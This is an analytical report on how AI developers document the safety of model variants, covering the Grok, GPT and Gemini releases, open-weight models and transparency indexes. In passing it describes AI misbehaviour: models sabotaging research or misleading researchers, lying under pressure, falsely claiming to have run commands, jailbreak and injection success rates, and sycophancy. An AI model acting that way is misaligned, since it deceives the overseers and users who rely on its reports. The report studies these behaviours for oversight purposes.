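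OpenAI's policies also treat the period before release as risky. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that Astra needed extra safety layers during development as well as at release. In the GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, OpenAI describes how a model doing AI research could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments. The damage might look like ordinary work and go unnoticed until it had weakened the safety measures for later models, and it could happen even if the model were never released.

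Staff need to learn about these risks first, and can do so without a public document, but the speedrun and the attack on Hugging Face both affected people outside OpenAI. Outsiders also have to decide how far to trust the next model, which an internal model may have helped build. They don't need a full card for every experiment, but when a company runs a model on this scale that is more capable than any it has released, they need more than one sentence on safeguards.

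### Disclosure short of a full card

Several existing documents provide some safety information about unreleased models. *Path to Astra* gave the model's cyber rating two days before its release. Company-wide risk reports like Anthropic's can also cover models that only staff use.

OpenAI's main system cards now also cover internal use. The Astra card has a section on it that takes up no more than one of its 70-plus pages, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one too. These sections are useful but late, since OpenAI publishes them only if it releases the model, after staff have already been using it.

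OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, an index of the company's safety posts, lists a framework for reporting misalignment, published with six initial reports. Such reports don't depend on a release, so they could cover a shelved model, but only if it had a known incident. The index also lists guidelines for safety cases during training. These cases are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to keep developing.

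The easiest disclosure to add would be the result of a check that OpenAI already runs. In the Astra card, OpenAI describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for Astra and similar models, so staff cannot use one until it passes. It is unclear whether the Navier–Stokes model had to pass before it was used, because OpenAI described that project as an evaluation. With its next research announcement, OpenAI could state which version of the model it checked, when, and the result.

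## Practice at xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published separate cards for many versions of its Grok models instead of addenda to a main card. That should leave little for a variant to inherit, but xAI still carries some findings from one Grok product to another, in one case with a single sentence. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have released the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test those models and their variants without the developer's help.

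### The Grok series

xAI says on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes detailed model cards "for each of our frontier models". The table shows the record for the main releases and their variants as of 4 December 2026.

| Version | Released | Safety document | Link to another version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Card dated 20 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 Heavy | July 2025 | Not mentioned in Grok 4's card | None |
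| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Own card, 26 August 2025 | Same approach to testing as Grok 4 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Own card, 19 September 2025 | Three risk assessments "remain unchanged" from Grok 4 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Own card, 14 July 2026 | None |
| Grok Build, a coding agent | Ran Grok 4.5, then 4.6 | One line in each model's card | Refusal results "also apply" |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | Own card, same day | Safety results printed beside Grok 4.5's |
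| Grok 4.7 | By 4 December 2026 | Card announced, but a search on 4 December did not find it | Unclear |

### Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Eight days later, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described the missing card as an industry-standard document. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated six weeks after the launch. It covers the API configuration for outside developers and the Web configuration for xAI's consumer apps.

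On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the Web version of Grok 4 scored 71% and the API version 60%, compared with about 22% for human experts. xAI doesn't explain the gap, but since both versions run the same model, it presumably comes from differences in prompts, tools or other settings. Testing only the API version would have understated what the consumer product could do in biology.

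The alignment findings have the opposite problem. xAI published rates of deception, political bias and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes) for the API version, but not for Web, the version that ordinary consumers used.

xAI also sold a more powerful version, Grok 4 Heavy, for $300 a month, according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. A wiki article, systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, describes Heavy as a configuration that follows several lines of reasoning in parallel. If so, it had much the same relation to Grok 4 as GPT-5.5 Pro has to GPT-5.5. Unlike OpenAI with Pro, xAI neither extended the parent's results to Heavy nor reported separate tests of it in the Grok 4 card, although it called the model's biology skills its "area of highest concern" and extra computation might improve them.

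xAI wrote in the card that it had put filters for biological and chemical weapons "across all product surfaces", which presumably included Heavy. But a filter tested on Grok 4's users may face harder requests from people who pay for a stronger model.

Microsoft assessed Grok 4 less favourably than xAI did. Its *Grok 4* page for Azure cloud customers says Microsoft's tests found the model "less aligned" than others it had evaluated and offered through Azure. The page mentions lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks but gives no figures, so the finding counts as *reported*. In xAI's tests, the API version answered almost no harmful requests, even under jailbreaks.

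Both results may be right. xAI found that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt (its standing instructions) contained the refusal policy. If Microsoft tested the model without that prompt, the model lacked one of its safeguards. The two companies may also have used different questions. A customer who gets Grok through a reseller needs to know which instructions and filters come with it before relying on xAI's refusal scores.

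### Grok 4 Fast and the limits of a smaller model

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers a cheaper, quicker model that can also answer without reasoning first. xAI tested the model itself, in both modes where it measured misuse and alignment. But it printed none of Grok 4's scores for comparison, so readers have to put the two cards side by side:

| Test | Grok 4, API | Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | Grok 4 Fast, no reasoning |
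|---|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure (%) | 43 | 47 | 63 |
| Political bias (0 to 1) | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Harmful agent requests answered (%) | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Successful hijacking by injected instructions (%) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Virology troubleshooting (% correct) | 60 | 54.5 | Not published |
| Hacking challenges solved (%) | 43 | 30 | Not published |

The capability results fit the usual argument that a smaller or faster model is no more dangerous than its larger counterpart. xAI concluded that Grok 4 Fast "approaches but remains below" Grok 4 in abilities that could be misused. This holds for biology, chemistry and practical hacking, but on a multiple-choice test of hacking knowledge, Grok 4 Fast scored 81.4% and Grok 4 scored 79%.

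Applying Grok 4's political bias score to this model would have been a serious error, because the score more than doubled. In the bias test, the model answers paired questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and whether liberals are more violent than conservatives, and a second model judges whether the two answers differ in tone. xAI noted that biased answers could affect public discourse because Grok answers questions on the social network X.

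Training may not explain all of the differences. xAI tested Grok 4 with standing instructions to be honest, and says that these also reduced bias. The deployed instructions for Grok 4 Fast did not tell it to be honest. When xAI added a short line that did, the model's rate of lying fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning on and from 63% to 54% with it off, a much larger effect than that of the change from Grok 4 to Grok 4 Fast.

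The card is also inconsistent about this safeguard. xAI writes in its description of the honesty test that it implements the honesty instruction in Grok 4 Fast, but writes in the results that the deployed prompt does not include one. Another sentence describes how xAI trains "Grok 4 Code", a different model. xAI appears to have reused text from other cards without fully adapting it. Reusing the definition of a test is harmless, but here the reused text leaves a false statement about how the product protects users.

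xAI also wrote that its assessments of autonomous hacking, radiological and nuclear risks "remain unchanged" from Grok 4's. The hacking part has *measured* support, since the new model solved fewer challenges. For radiological and nuclear weapons there was no test result to inherit. xAI had not evaluated Grok 4 in those areas, arguing that governments restrict the information and monitor the materials. This *reasoned* claim carries over to Grok 4 Fast easily because it is about the world and not about a particular model. For the same reason, it would never reveal that a new model had become better at working out what governments keep secret.

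### A coding model that people can also chat with

xAI took a sensible view of intended use in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025). It had built the model for programming, but noted that customers could use it for general chat through the API, and followed the same approach to safety testing as for Grok 4. OpenAI reasoned the other way about GPT-5.2-Codex four months later.

xAI ran the tests, but Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that, according to the company's own documents, the release violated the safety policy xAI had published the same month. California's SB 53 was not yet in force, so breaking the policy had no consequence under that law. The case also shows that separate cards let outsiders compare a variant's published results with the developer's policy, which they cannot do if the developer only states that the parent's findings still apply.

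A card can also stop matching the product a customer receives. According to the wiki article, xAI retired Grok Code Fast 1 on 15 May 2026 and redirected requests for it to a newer model, Grok Build 0.1. It also redirected requests for the original Grok 4 to Grok 4.3. A company whose software still used the old name would then have received a different model from the one the 2025 card described.

xAI kept some of its tests constant as the series developed, which makes comparison easier. It used the same refusal test in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and again in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). For Grok 4.20 it ran its tests with a single agent unless it stated otherwise, although it also offered a mode in which several agents work together. As with Heavy, the more powerful setting is the one with less evidence.

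### Grok 4.5 and the line about Grok Build

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI now also trades as SpaceXAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the company launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July as a model for coding and agentic work. The model's card is dated 14 July. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with SB 53. The card would be too late to serve as the law's transparency report, unless SpaceXAI had already published the required information elsewhere.

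SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) introduces its refusal results with its most important claim about findings carrying over to another product: "The below evaluations and results also apply to Grok Build." Grok Build is a coding agent that works in a programmer's terminal. The results cover general harmful requests, child safety, and requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

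The claim is *asserted*, because SpaceXAI cites no separate refusal test in Grok Build and gives no reason to believe it. An obvious one is that Grok Build runs the same model by default, so the model will probably refuse a plain request for a nerve agent recipe in either product. But the test questions resemble what people ask a consumer chatbot. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and may receive a harmful task in small, innocent-looking steps, so the questions may miss the requests that matter most.

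SpaceXAI published the card before adding Grok 4.5 to its consumer apps. It had therefore tested the model on questions typical of a product it had not yet launched, and it extended the results to another product that was already available. It did not say that the results also applied to Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX acquired, or to the add-ins for Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint, all of which also offered the model.

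Filters may also differ between these products. SpaceXAI wrote in July that it "may" add filters to Grok 4.5, and in August that it uses them with Grok 4.6 on "some deployment surfaces", without listing those surfaces. In the July card, SpaceXAI also explained that in Grok Build, the weapons refusal policy and a filter for risky inputs still apply when the agent uses biology tools, but it left this explanation out of the August card.

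Neither card includes a prompt injection test. In 2025, xAI measured how often hostile tools and users could hijack Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast. It stopped publishing this result at a poor time, because the risk is greater for a model that reads other people's code and office documents. Customers can't use the 2025 figures instead, because those describe older models with different instructions.

### Grok 4.6 and its parent

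Grok 4.6 is a variant of Grok 4.5. The model card presents it as the latest member of a family, but SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a filing for the European market, lists it as a "fine-tuning of Grok 4.5" and names Grok 4.5 as the model it depends on.

Despite this close relationship, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) contains new tests of nearly every safety subject, with Grok 4.5's score next to most results. It appeared on the day of release. For a fine-tuned model this is better documentation than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 received, and it shows why the tests were worth repeating:

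| Failure rate (%) | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Complying with dual-use hacking requests | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Complying under standard jailbreaks | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Complying on StrongREJECT | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Failing to handle self-harm conversations properly | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Lying under pressure | 0.67 | 1.90 |
| Making unsupported factual claims | 0.98 | 1.7 |

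SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 "generally refuses more reliably" than its parent. This is fair for the refusal tests it was describing, and biology and chemistry refusals also improved, from about 97% to 100%. But the failure rate on StrongREJECT more than doubled and lying almost tripled, and SpaceXAI published these figures without comment.

Some of the changes could be due to chance. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of questions in its honesty test, which it adapted from a public set of 1,000 called MASK. If it also used about 1,000, the number of lies rose from roughly 7 to 19. Two equally honest models would differ by that much about 3% of the time. With a dozen independent safety results, the chance of at least one difference that unlikely would be about 31%, so the rise justifies further honesty testing but doesn't prove a decline.

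The drop in Grok's lying rate from 43% for Grok 4 to 0.67% for Grok 4.5 also doesn't show that Grok became much more honest, because SpaceXAI changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as a lie. The change is reasonable, but it means the new rate can't be compared with the rate in any earlier card.

The August system card for Grok 4.6 omits two tests included in the July card for Grok 4.5, and does not address the subjects they covered. One test measured whether Grok framed factual answers more favourably to one side of a political dispute, and Grok 4.5 showed bias in 20.4% of cases. The other, FalseClaimBench, checked whether a coding agent claimed to have made edits or run commands when it had not. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, well ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 59%. SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.6 as able to complete longer tasks on its own, and on such tasks a user depends more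 on the agent's own account of its work.

The card also gives scores for biological risk but not enough information to judge them. SpaceXAI says that Grok 4.6 is below the safety thresholds in its framework, but doesn't state those thresholds in the card. It also says that outside evaluators, who received a version without restrictions, confirmed its findings on hacking. It doesn't name the evaluators in that passage or give any of their figures, so this support is only *reported*.

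### Corrections to the Grok cards

On 17 August, five days after publishing the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for hacking requests, self-harm and honesty. The change log lists the tests but not the old scores, so readers cannot tell from the log how large the corrections were.

Revisions can also introduce mistakes. The original July card gave Grok 4.5 a score of 85.3% on a web research test. The revised version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, lists 38.4%, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 40.7%. These match the two models' scores on an unrelated database test in the same document. SpaceXAI evidently copied the wrong numbers, since the August card gives 85.3% again. The error did not concern safety, but a similar one in a table of refusal rates could mislead readers relying on the newest version.

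The July revision also improved a comparison on a test of exploiting known vulnerabilities. SpaceXAI originally scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 0% because the model had refused every task. The revised card uses 78.1%, a result from Anthropic's own documents that was obtained without safeguards and so measures ability rather than refusals. A customer who took 0% as the limit of the model's hacking skill would have seriously underestimated it.

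### A larger change behind a smaller number

Grok 4.7 was a much bigger change from Grok 4.6 than the previous update was, although the version numbers don't show it. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* says that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained the model together, using a larger base model and a longer period of reinforcement learning on problems that take many hours. Grok 4.6's safety findings are therefore weak evidence about Grok 4.7, even though the two models share a name, a price and many users.

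Cursor refers to an official card that documents Grok 4.7's capabilities and safeguard tests, which suggests that the card exists, but the search on 4 December did not find it. Cursor's own page has benchmark results for coding, office work, law and medicine, but none for safety.

On 10 November, Musk said Grok 4.8 was still in training and would have a "soft rollout to Bot users" that week, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. Under SB 53, even a limited rollout to customers would normally require a report by its first day.

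### What open weights let outsiders check

Outsiders can study a closed model only through the developer's products or partners. If a developer publishes the weights, a researcher can run the parent and the variant on the same questions, with the same settings and grader. This avoids the problem with the two Grok cards, which are hard to compare because the models had different standing instructions.

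Researchers have already done this in the fine-tuning experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without waiting for a developer to write an addendum.

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The centre is part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in promoting American models, so independent replication would be valuable. Researchers can attempt this because DeepSeek released the model's weights.

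Such tests could also show the effect of extra reasoning. In December 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of both V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, a variant trained to reason at greater length. A laboratory could use these weights to compare the two models on biology, hacking and deception. Outsiders can compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5 Pro only through the access OpenAI gives them.

Outside testing has gaps, however. It usually begins after release, and researchers tend to choose well-known models, so an obscure coding or mathematics variant may get no attention. Testers also cannot tell from the weights whether training rewarded cheating, which is the main reason to suspect a coding model's honesty. Companies that publish some weights also keep others private. Alibaba did so with Qwen3-Max in 2025, so researchers could not inspect its largest model as they could Qwen3-8B.

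### Safeguards that stay behind

A downloaded model lacks some of the safeguards in the developer's own product. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek compared the model alone with the model behind the company's risk control system. It judged R1 alone to be moderately safe by the standards of leading models, and safer with the control system. Someone who runs the weights on a private server gets only the model, unless they add their own filters.

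This is similar to the difference between Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, except that an open-weight developer can't choose who gets the less protected version, as Anthropic can. It also can't recall a model after finding a fault. OpenAI could pause its long-horizon model and update Operator's injection monitor after finding problems. Meta or DeepSeek can publish a corrected model, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it or remove any refusals through further training.

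The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open weights. Meta did such testing for the Code World Model, a specialised coding model it released in September 2025, and published the results in a separate preparedness report. The tests covered the risk areas in Meta's safety framework and the model's tendency to behave in misaligned ways. Meta concluded that the model added no frontier risk beyond what already existed, and gave that as its reason for releasing the weights. This comparison makes sense for a single release, but each new open model could raise the baseline against which the next is judged.

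### Technical reports and Chinese filings

Open-weight developers often publish a technical report with a new model. The report covers the architecture, training and benchmark results, and may be far more informative than a system card about how the developer built the model. But it can substitute for a system card only if it also contains safety tests. Alibaba's Qwen3 report of May 2025 includes a group of "alignment" benchmarks, but these measure how well the model follows instructions and writes, not whether it deceives users or refuses dangerous requests.

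Some Chinese technical reports include safety results. In 2025 Moonshot published red-team results for Kimi K2, covering harmful content and several kinds of attack, and Zhipu published GLM-4.5's scores on a multiple-choice safety test. A multiple-choice test measures whether a model can recognise the safe answer, which is weaker evidence of safety than its responses to harmful requests. Both companies have since released other models, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which need their own safety results.

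Chinese developers may also have assessments that the public never sees. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with regulators. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not the companies' assessments. The lack of a safety section in a Chinese report therefore does not prove that the developer ran no tests.

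For a user abroad, though, an unpublished assessment cannot raise the grade of an inheritance claim. The filing also concerns a service in China that runs with filters and monitoring. Even if the authorities published it, it would be poor evidence about the same weights without those protections, or about a variant another company trained from those weights.

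## Releases with a late safety report or none

When critics say a company released a model without a safety report, they may mean any of four things. The company may have published nothing about the model's safety, or nothing until customers had access. It may have posted test scores without a report to explain them, or it may treat another model's card as covering the new one.

| Situation | Example | What the public had |
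|---|---|---|
| No document | GPT-4.1, 14 April to 14 May 2025 | A launch post with capability scores |
| Late document | Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 25 March 2025 | No card for the first few weeks |
| Scores without a report | GPT-4.1, from 14 May 2025 | A web page covering four kinds of test |
| Coverage by another card | o3-pro, from 10 June 2025 | One sentence referring readers to o3's card |

Between none and three of these models lacked a safety report, depending on what qualifies as a report and the date of the count. None had its own card on the day of release, but all three are covered if later scores and other models' cards are included. Deep research would have counted as undocumented for 23 days and Grok 4 for six weeks, while GPT-5.6-Cyber launched with a card promised for later.

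### "Not a frontier model": GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to outside developers in April 2025, along with two smaller versions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* presented the model as better than GPT-4o at coding and following instructions, and able to take in about eight times as much text. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, although it had published them for earlier fine-tuned models. Asked about OpenAI's policy, a spokesperson pointed to the "plausible chance" test in the Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post in which the company said it would prioritise safety testing for models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

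For catastrophic risks, it is decent reasoning that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 75.7% for OpenAI's older o1. It beat o1 at fixing real software problems, 54.6% to 41.0%, but two days later OpenAI released o3, which set a new record on that test. The review *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* also described the model as a modest step. However, OpenAI had not consistently limited system cards to frontier models, since it had published one for the small o3-mini in January. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accepted that people could disagree about whether fine-tuned models need testing, but he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

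The reason is much weaker for refusals and obedience to restrictions, which do not depend on a model being the most capable. SplxAI, a company that sells red teaming, set up a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules and ran more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Adding OpenAI's recommended wording to the existing instructions did not help. Writing new instructions from scratch did, but took the team four to five hours. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but the results would still have been useful to a business moving its chatbot from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

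OpenAI published some scores on 14 May, the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, on a new web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* relayed them. For comparison, OpenAI (2024) had given most of the same scores for GPT-4o in the o1 system card, and it published the one for StrongREJECT in early 2025:

| Test (1 is best) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
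| Refusing standard harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Refusing more difficult ones | 0.713 | 0.86 |
| Resisting the most effective jailbreaks in StrongREJECT | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Putting system instructions before the user's | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Answering short factual questions | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Answering questions about people | 0.50 | 0.63 |

GPT-4.1 matched or beat GPT-4o on every test except StrongREJECT, where it also scored below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini. The comparison is rough because the scores come from documents published months apart, but the decline is consistent with SplxAI's finding that GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse. GPT-4.1 did well against jailbreaks collected from human testers, scoring 0.96.

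OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), which has no tests of dangerous capabilities or deception, was a poor substitute for a system card. The company calls the hub's scores a "snapshot" and advises readers to consider them alongside its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had no card. A year later, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* still directed readers to the hub for GPT-4.1's results.

Some evidence on deception came on 27 August 2025, when OpenAI (2025) and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists GPT-4.1 among the models tested and deceptive behaviour among the topics covered. Developers had been using GPT-4.1 for more than four months when the results appeared. Betley and colleagues found GPT-4.1 more prone than GPT-4o to emergent misalignment, which would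 have mattered to customers who planned to fine-tune it.

OpenAI now publishes safety documents for many models besides its most capable ones. It published a card for the lighter GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026 and an addendum for the cheap GPT-6.1 Terra in October. But the March 2026 release note for GPT-5.4 mini refers readers to a blog post and mentions no safety document.

### "Same model, more computing": o1-pro and o3-pro

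OpenAI introduced o1 pro mode in December 2024 in a $200 monthly subscription. *Higher Reasoning* describes it as o1 processing more tokens before it answers. OpenAI published the o1 card that month, and its introduction lists o1 and o1-mini as the models covered. Later in the card, OpenAI writes that the evaluations "pertain to the full family of o1 models", which might include pro mode, but it does not explain there why results from ordinary o1 would apply to a version that thinks for longer. The release notes have no entry for o1-pro's launch, so OpenAI seems to have left readers to infer why the results would apply.

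OpenAI did explain why o3-pro had no system card of its own. Its release-day announcement said that o3-pro used "the same underlying model as o3" and referred readers to o3's card for full safety details. This claim is *reasoned*. The announcement also reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category tested, including science. A model can be more useful without being more dangerous, but even a small increase in o3's capabilities could have required a higher risk rating. OpenAI had rated o3 below High in biology while warning that its models were close to that level, and it treated ChatGPT agent as High 37 days after releasing o3-pro.

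Comments on *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* quote two critics of OpenAI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that the term "system card" exists because the model is not the only thing that matters. He wrote that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment to save time, it should have said so. The blogger thezvi wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own results, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

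A commenter on the same post argued in defence that a developer testing a model properly should allow for anything a malicious user might build around it, including a program that asks the same question many times and picks the best answer. If the model is safe even then, the commenter reasoned, a pro version adds no new danger. The argument is good as long as the parent model's tests included such a program. The commenter suggested checking by building one and comparing its scores with the ordinary model's. An outsider can only approximate OpenAI's version, because customers cannot see the model's full reasoning.

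OpenAI improved its explanation in the GPT-5 card of August 2025. The company called the ordinary thinking model's results "strong proxies" for the pro version, but tested the pro version separately in biology, where the ordinary model was near the High threshold. But according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, OpenAI published no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 or GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

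The post's writers noticed the gap only because they mistakenly ran a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro, which cost $6,000, and got much higher scores than they expected from GPT-5.2 Thinking. After readers told them about the earlier explanations, they conceded that the pro models were probably the thinking models with extra computation. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's classifiers, but still wanted separate tests. In April 2026, OpenAI again gave the reason and ran selected tests for the GPT-5.5 card.

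### "Experimental release": Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" on 25 March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no model card, and that critics thought this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. The campaign group PauseAI says the first safety report came almost a month after public access began. On 28 April Google updated the card to mention outside testers, without naming them.

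If the capability scores were firm enough to publish in March, Google could have published preliminary safety scores for the same version. OpenAI did something similar in June 2026, when it published a preview card for GPT-5.6 while only a small group of partners had access. The "experimental" label is a reason to wait, because the model may change and leave its report out of date. That reason would be persuasive for a trial with a few partners, but Google had opened this model to the public and was promoting it as its most capable, with a lead on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

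In August 2025, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had made at the 2024 summit. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that PauseAI published the letter. The signatories asked Google for a fixed timeline for publishing future safety evaluations. A spokesperson told TIME that Google was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

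This reply did not answer the complaint about timing, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still publish the results late. Google also acknowledged that it had given the institute the model only after the March release. PauseAI's analysis was more careful than the letter's accusation. PauseAI concluded that the late report violated the spirit of one commitment, and that the explicit violation was Google's failure to say whether governments had taken part in testing.

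Google did publish cards at launch for two later releases, Deep Think in August 2025 and its computer-use model in October. Both were variants of Gemini 2.5, and the computer-use card relied on the evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these releases are weak evidence of how quickly Google would document a new flagship.

### What the independent counts measure

The best-known transparency scores provide little information about variants. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies out of 100. Seven companies reported on their own practices, and the researchers prepared reports for the other six. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before.

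The index assesses one flagship model per company, and Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 for OpenAI. OpenAI's score would therefore be the same whether or not it published good system cards for GPT-4.1 and o3-pro. The index also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a safety report is missing. It does suggest this for the two lowest scorers, since Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* says they shared no information about their models' risks or how they reduce them.

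For the July edition of Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), expert reviewers graded nine companies. The grades for information sharing, based on ten indicators, ranged from B+ to D-. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the overall scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. A developer with a good flagship card and a well-written safety policy could get a respectable grade while selling an undocumented variant.

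*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card, but only 75.2% had a card with safety-specific content, which leaves about 122 models whose cards had none. The 75.2% is based on a search for safety-related keywords, so it may include cards that mention safety without reporting a test.

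*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a similar imbalance in a smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, but only about 60% explained which uses were out of scope. These samples include many variants, but models with downloadable weights are a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google documents its paid products.

*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audits 14 widely used image and video generators and is the closest thing to a count of commercial models. Several of the generators, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine, had no public card. Of the cards that existed, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety and child sexual abuse material. The audit covered only published documents, so a generator without a card may still have safeguards.

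None of these studies shows what share of commercial language model variants lack their own safety document. To find out, researchers would have to list every model and setting a company sells, then sort each into one of the four situations as of a fixed date. They could start with the companies' release notes and price lists, which include variants missing from the flagship indexes.

### What a card for every release would cost

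Writing a full system card for every change would be a heavy burden. OpenAI's release notes list at least ten updates to existing ChatGPT models between January 2025 and May 2026, about one every seven weeks, not counting new model launches. Some were as small as a new default personality.

Delaying a release to wait for its report can also harm users. If OpenAI had held back its October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant until the addendum was ready, people in distress would have waited another 24 days for much safer answers.

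Requiring a card for every release would probably also produce boilerplate. Nearly every model on Hugging Face has a card, but the cards often contain nothing about safety. Reused text can leave false statements in a card, as it apparently did with Grok 4 Fast.

Small updates can't simply be exempt from safety reporting. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update after four days because the model had become too agreeable. In June, it released an o4-mini update intended only to improve the length of the model's answers, then withdrew it within a week after monitoring detected more flagged content.

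### A one-page alternative

A developer could instead publish one page on the day of release. It would name the parent model, describe the changes, list the tests repeated on the variant, and give a reason for each finding carried over from the parent. A standard format would make releases easier to compare. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for "living" system cards that record updates and hazard fixes, as software changelogs do, and criticizes most current cards for being PDFs or web pages that software cannot easily process.

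Public facts are enough to fill in most of the page for GPT-4.1. OpenAI's launch post compares the model with GPT-4o but doesn't name a parent model. Microsoft, which also sells GPT-4.1, calls the GPT-4.1 series the latest iteration of the GPT-4o family.

| Field | Entry for GPT-4.1 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Developers in April 2025, ChatGPT on 14 May | |
| Parent | GPT-4o family, according to Microsoft | |
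| Changes | Better coding and instruction following; input limit raised from 128,000 to 1 million tokens | |
| Tests repeated | Refusals, jailbreaks, factual accuracy, priority of instructions | Measured, but published a month late |
| Dangerous capabilities | No scores; OpenAI cited its policy on frontier models | Reasoned |
| Deception and other alignment findings | Nothing at release | Silent |
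| Known problem | May take instructions more literally | Reported |

OpenAI could have completed the page in April with little effort. It knew how it had made the model, and it later said that GPT-4.1 had gone through "standard safety evaluations". If it had printed GPT-4o's scores beside the new ones, customers could have noticed the weaker StrongREJECT result and retested their chatbots before switching. The row on deception would have been nearly empty, but readers would at least have known that OpenAI was offering no evidence.

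OpenAI's single sentence on o3-pro already identified the parent model and gave a reason for relying on its system card. The page would also have listed any repeated tests, even if the entry was "none", which is the kind of admission Brundage wanted.

Some releases need more than one page. A new flagship such as Gemini 2.5 Pro needs a full card because too little of the safety testing on earlier models applies to it, although a page of preliminary results would have been better than several weeks without any. A variant also needs more thorough testing if its parent is just below a danger threshold, as o3 was in biology.

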